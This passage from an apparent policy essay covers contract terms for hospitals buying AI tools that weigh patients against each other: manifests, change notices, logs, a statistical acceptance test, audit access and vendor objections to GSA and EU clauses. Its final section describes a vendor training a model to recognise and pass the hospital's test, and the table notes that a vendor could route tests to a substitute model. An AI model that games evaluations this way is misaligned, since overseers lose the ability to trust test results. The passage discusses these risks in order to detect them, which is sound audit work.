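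5. The vendor keeps the last approved version available for comparison.
6. The vendor and the hospital keep logs that link each recommendation to a manifest.
7. If the product fails a test, the vendor restores the approved version, repairs the new one by a fixed date and identifies the patients affected.

A vendor that rents its base model from a developer can't hash it. In that case, the manifest should give the model's dated version name, which is weaker evidence than a hash, and the vendor should run a change detector on the model.

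### Changes, old versions and logs

The manifest also defines what counts as a change. The June draft of the GSA clause covered any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that hundreds or thousands of routine changes a day could meet that definition. It proposed covering only changes likely to have an effect, weighed by risk. That would let the vendor decide which changes qualify, and an engineer who retrains an adapter to read scanned notes may sincerely believe the change can't affect who gets a kidney. With a manifest, a changed hash requires notice whatever the vendor believes. Adding a server or repairing the login page doesn't alter the manifest, so neither needs notice. An urgent security fix could go live at once if the hospital tests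 it within five working days.

Vendors also worry about having to report changes they can't see. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the federal government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor often doesn't know about a developer's update unless the developer publishes release notes. It proposed requiring notice only of changes the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. The hospital can accept this limit because hourly change detection costs a few dollars a year at most and makes many unannounced updates discoverable.

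Zava recommends that private buyers copy GSA's period of access to both old and new versions, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The hospital can make the request easier to grant by asking the vendor to restore the old version within two working days of a request, rather than keep it running all year. Adapters take so little storage that the vendor can keep every one it has installed. The vendor can't stop the developer from retiring the base model, so Zava suggests asking to see the developer's own notice alongside the vendor's migration dates, which would tell the hospital how long it has to test both versions.

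Each log entry should contain the time, the manifest's hash, the full input, the settings, the answer and the doctor's decision. The Coalition called it unworkable to log every use by staff who treat a model as a general office tool. This objection is fair for drafting letters but not for choosing between patients. The Association for Competitive Technology found a conflict in the June draft, which required contractors to delete government data when a contract ends but also to preserve records for 90 days after a security incident. Disputes about past allocations create the same conflict, so the hospital's contract should state that the duty to preserve records overrides the duty to delete them. The vendor should keep the logs and adapters for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

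The June draft also required contractors to pay for removing a model that failed to comply, but set no deadline for repairing it. The Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. According to Will, GSA's final clause caps these costs at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. A hospital could reasonably accept a 30-day repair period and a similar cap, as long as the failed model makes no recommendations in the meantime. The vendor should restore the approved version within one working day, or the hospital should stop using the product.

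The vendor should then rerun the logged cases on the approved version and list every recommendation that changes. Some of the resulting decisions can be revisited, such as a denied benefit claim, but others, such as a kidney transplant, cannot be reversed.

### An acceptance test with numbers

Suppose the committee has declared that a dependent counts for 10 to 15 years of age. The main clause could read:

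> The Buyer shall test the Product through the interface its doctors use, on at least 1,850 pairs of patients that the Vendor has not seen. The Buyer shall present each pair in both orders and in four wordings. The Product passes if the 95% confidence interval for the weight of one dependent, measured in years of patient age, lies wholly between 10 and 15 years. The Buyer shall repeat the test, with new pairs, after every change to the Manifest.

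The number of pairs follows from the width of the range, which leaves 2.5 years on either side of its midpoint. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way from the estimate, and the estimate will itself fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. A model whose true rate is 12.5 years will therefore pass about 95% of the time if the standard error is 2.5/(2 × 1.96), or 0.64 years. When the patients in each pair differ by one dependent and are nearly tied, the number of independent answers needed is about

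n = 4 / (s × SE)²

where SE is that standard error and s is how much the choice model's score u changes with each year of age. With a weight of 0.40 per decade, s is 0.04 and n is about 6,100. If answers to the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the eight answers to each pair are worth 3.3 independent ones, so the test needs about 1,850 pairs and 14,800 questions. At 300 tokens a question and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $44 without reasoning. A model twice as decisive would need only about a quarter as many answers, so the hospital should run a small pilot before writing the number into the contract.

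The same answers can support two more requirements, if the auditor varies the other attributes independently of age and dependents.

| Quantity, in years of age | 95% interval must lie within |
|---|---|
| One dependent | 10 to 15 |
| Each barred attribute, such as being married | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Being listed first instead of second | −5 to 5 |

A compliant model can fail this test. One with a true rate of 11 years, which the committee would accept, passes only about 35% of the time, so the vendor should aim for the middle of the range or pay for a larger test. The opposite error is rare, since a model at exactly 15 years passes 2.5% of the time. But if the vendor could test that model five times, it would pass at least once about 12% of the time. The contract should allow one retest when the interval crosses a limit, and otherwise require a repaired model before another attempt.

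The hospital should try the test during the pilot, as Zava recommends, and keep it in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a service for running tests on models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A buyer who relied on it would have had to rebuild the test elsewhere.

### Access without the parameters

The acceptance test needs only query access, but finding the cause of a failure may require more access. A vendor that won't hand over its model's parameters can still offer several kinds of access.

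| Access | Audit methods it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the current and previous versions | Acceptance test, comparison of versions, search for unexpected differences, ancestry test, self-reports | The vendor could route the test to a different model |
| Log probabilities or logits as well | The same tests with fewer questions, sorting files by how far they shifted, cheap change detection; Diff Mining with full logits | Much less useful if the model reasons before answering |
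| Vendor runs the test while the buyer watches | Hashes of the running files, swaps of adapters and prompts, comparison of activations | The vendor sees the cases, and an observer can miss a substitution |
| Escrow | After release, every method that uses the deposited files, including weight diffing and retraining | The deposit may be incomplete or out of date |
| Independent auditor with the files and training data | All of these, plus data attribution and membership tests | Costs most, and an auditor the vendor pays has a reason to please it |

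Log probabilities let the auditor ask fewer questions because they give the score u for each case, while an ordinary answer is only one random draw based on that score. A vendor may still refuse to return them because they can help competitors copy the model.

In escrow, a neutral company holds the files and releases them when an event listed in the contract occurs, such as a dispute over past allocations, the vendor's bankruptcy or its failure to restore an old version. The escrow company should load each deposit and run a few dozen test pairs, because an untested deposit may not work. A vendor that rents a closed base model can't deposit that model's parameters, but it can deposit its own prompts, training data and logs, and the adapter if the fine-tuning service lets customers download it.

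A hospital with little bargaining power should first ask for the right to query both the old and new versions of the model. This is enough to find out whether an exchange rate has changed, and the hospital can refuse the new version without knowing why the rate changed.

### What vendors objected to in the GSA drafts

GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft. Many were about political neutrality or data ownership, but others were about issues that would come up in any negotiation over moral weights.

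The June draft let the government request documents on a model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". The Coalition replied that integrators don't have this information, because the developer doesn't share its architecture, training data or internal tests. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties.

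The hospital can let the developer keep its secrets, since it can measure an exchange rate without them. The Coalition accepts that a contractor can document its own prompts and sample its outputs, and the vendor can also describe the data it used to train an adapter. If the vendor wants to keep a prompt secret, it can put the full text in escrow and show the hospital every line that concerns patients' attributes. But the measured exchange rates can't be confidential, because then the hospital couldn't explain them to a patient.

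Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but not the training data and code. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that a contractor can't audit the training choices behind such a model and so can't certify that nobody built a bias into it. Nvidia objected that the draft put duties on publishers who might never handle government data, Will reports, while Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of someone else's model. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) also asked GSA to revise duties that open-weight developers couldn't carry out.

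The base model's publisher has no contract with the hospital and should owe it nothing. The vendor should still have to pass the acceptance test, because it chose the model and can correct an inherited moral weight with an adapter or pick another model. The Coalition wanted liability only where the contractor's own configuration or conduct caused the problem. A fair compromise is to let the hospital reject a product that fails the test whatever the cause, but collect damages only if the vendor's configuration or conduct caused the failure. Open-weight models also make this audit easier, because the hospital can download the base model and keep it for later comparisons.

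**Subcontractors.** According to the Coalition, large model developers won't negotiate their standard terms or sign compliance statements for individual customers. It proposed relying on published security certificates instead. These may be adequate for protecting data, but they don't cover how a model weighs age against dependents. The hospital should drop the demand for the developer's signature and test every new version of the model.

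Smaller subcontractors need a different contract term. GSA's final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had urged. A company that labels fictional patients for the vendor may handle no government data, yet its labels could determine the exchange rate. The hospital's contract should therefore cover anyone who supplies labels, training cases, adapters or prompts, and require the vendor to record who did what.

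The June draft let the government keep its test data and methods secret unless it used them to terminate a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk of failing a test they couldn't prepare for. The association recognised that vendors might train a model to pass a known test, so it asked only for a general description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign.

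The hospital can tell the vendor the attributes, ranges, sample size and pass rule, and keep only the test cases secret. It can also give the vendor the hash of the test file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so the vendor can check that the hospital didn't choose the cases after seeing the answers. If the committee later changes the declared weights, the vendor should get time and payment to adapt.

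Vague criteria remain a problem in GSA's final clause, which allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public should be able to understand the requirements (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A requirement such as "between 10 and 15 years of age per dependent" meets that standard.

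**Cost to small firms.** A typical member of the Association for Competitive Technology has fewer than ten developers and no compliance staff. For comparison, the association cites the Defense Department's cost estimates for its cybersecurity programme. A small firm would pay about $6,000 a year to assess itself at the lowest level, and over $100,000 across three years for outside certification at the next. These estimates don't cover the GSA clause, but compliance costs of this size can quickly use up the profit on a small contract.

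The hospital has to concede part of this, because keeping records and restoring old versions takes staff time even if the queries are cheap. It can reduce the burden by writing the test, running it and paying for the first round, so that the vendor pays only for retests after its own changes. Hospitals could also share one template for generating test patients. PSC asked for a phased timeline, and a hospital could similarly spend the first 90 days only measuring, without penalties, before the product affects any real allocation.

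### European model clauses

Public buyers in Europe can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) as a template. The clauses come with a light version for other systems and a commentary. Unlike GSA's, they are voluntary, and a disclaimer says they are a working document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private buyers can also adapt individual clauses. An earlier draft (European Commission, 2023) suggested that buyers could use the clauses for simpler rule-based software as well, which would include a scoring formula like the one for lungs.

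The clauses cover only matters specific to AI, so the hospital still needs an ordinary contract around them. They also leave the hardest part, filling in the annexes, to the buyer. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which relies on annexes that are blank or almost blank. The 2025 update left the article largely unchanged. This is a serious weakness for a buyer without technical staff, who may sign the template with nothing useful in the annexes. A hospital that has drafted an acceptance test can include it in the annexes.

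According to Sanchez-Graells, most public purchases of AI will probably use the light version of the clauses, which has no default terms on corrective action or on compliance and audit. A hospital buying a kidney tool should therefore start from the high-risk version, even if nobody is sure how the AI Act classifies the tool. The hospital doesn't have to wait for the Act's high-risk duties to take effect, because a vendor that signs the clauses owes those duties under the contract.

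GSA's clause is stronger on changes and testing. A hospital could take those terms from GSA and the structure of the annexes from Europe, but would have to supply the exchange rates itself.

### How a buyer can weaken its own contract

A hospital that has declared no weights has no range to enforce. If the committee needs more time, the contract can temporarily limit how far the exchange rate may move from the rate measured at signing, for example to 2.5 years in either direction. Showing that two versions differ by less than this limit takes about twice as many pairs as testing one version against a fixed range of the same width, because both measurements contain errors. The limit should expire after six months so that an exchange rate nobody chose doesn't become permanent. The committee should settle its range before it learns the measured rate, since it may otherwise approve whatever the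 model already does.

Hospital staff can also change the model after it passes the acceptance test. An analyst might fine-tune it on last year's admissions, or a ward manager might add a line to the system prompt telling it to consider each patient's family. The vendor could then fairly refuse responsibility. The contract should require staff to keep any hospital adapter as a separate file, add it and any prompt changes to the manifest, and rerun the acceptance test before using them. If the product fails, the hospital can remove its changes and test again. The vendor is responsible if the product still fails. If it passes, the hospital has to fix or abandon its changes, even when the problem arises only from their combination with the vendor's adapter.

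Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Every question passes through the vendor's servers, so after one round the vendor has all 14,800. It might train the next adapter on them deliberately, or its engineers might include them accidentally by adding all customer queries to the training data. The contract should forbid both, but the hospital would have trouble detecting a breach, so it should also generate new pairs for each round. Because new pairs make it harder to compare results from year to year, the hospital has another reason to keep the approved version available, so that it can test the approved and current versions on the same pairs.

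A vendor could still learn the style of the test, so the hospital should change the wordings regularly and, for one round, use the old and new wordings together. If a dependent counts for 12 years in the old wordings and 20 in the new ones, the vendor may have trained the model to recognise the test. The hospital can also submit altered copies of past files through ordinary staff accounts during normal working hours. It must mark these copies in its own records, where the vendor can't see them, so that no doctor mistakes an invented patient for a real one.
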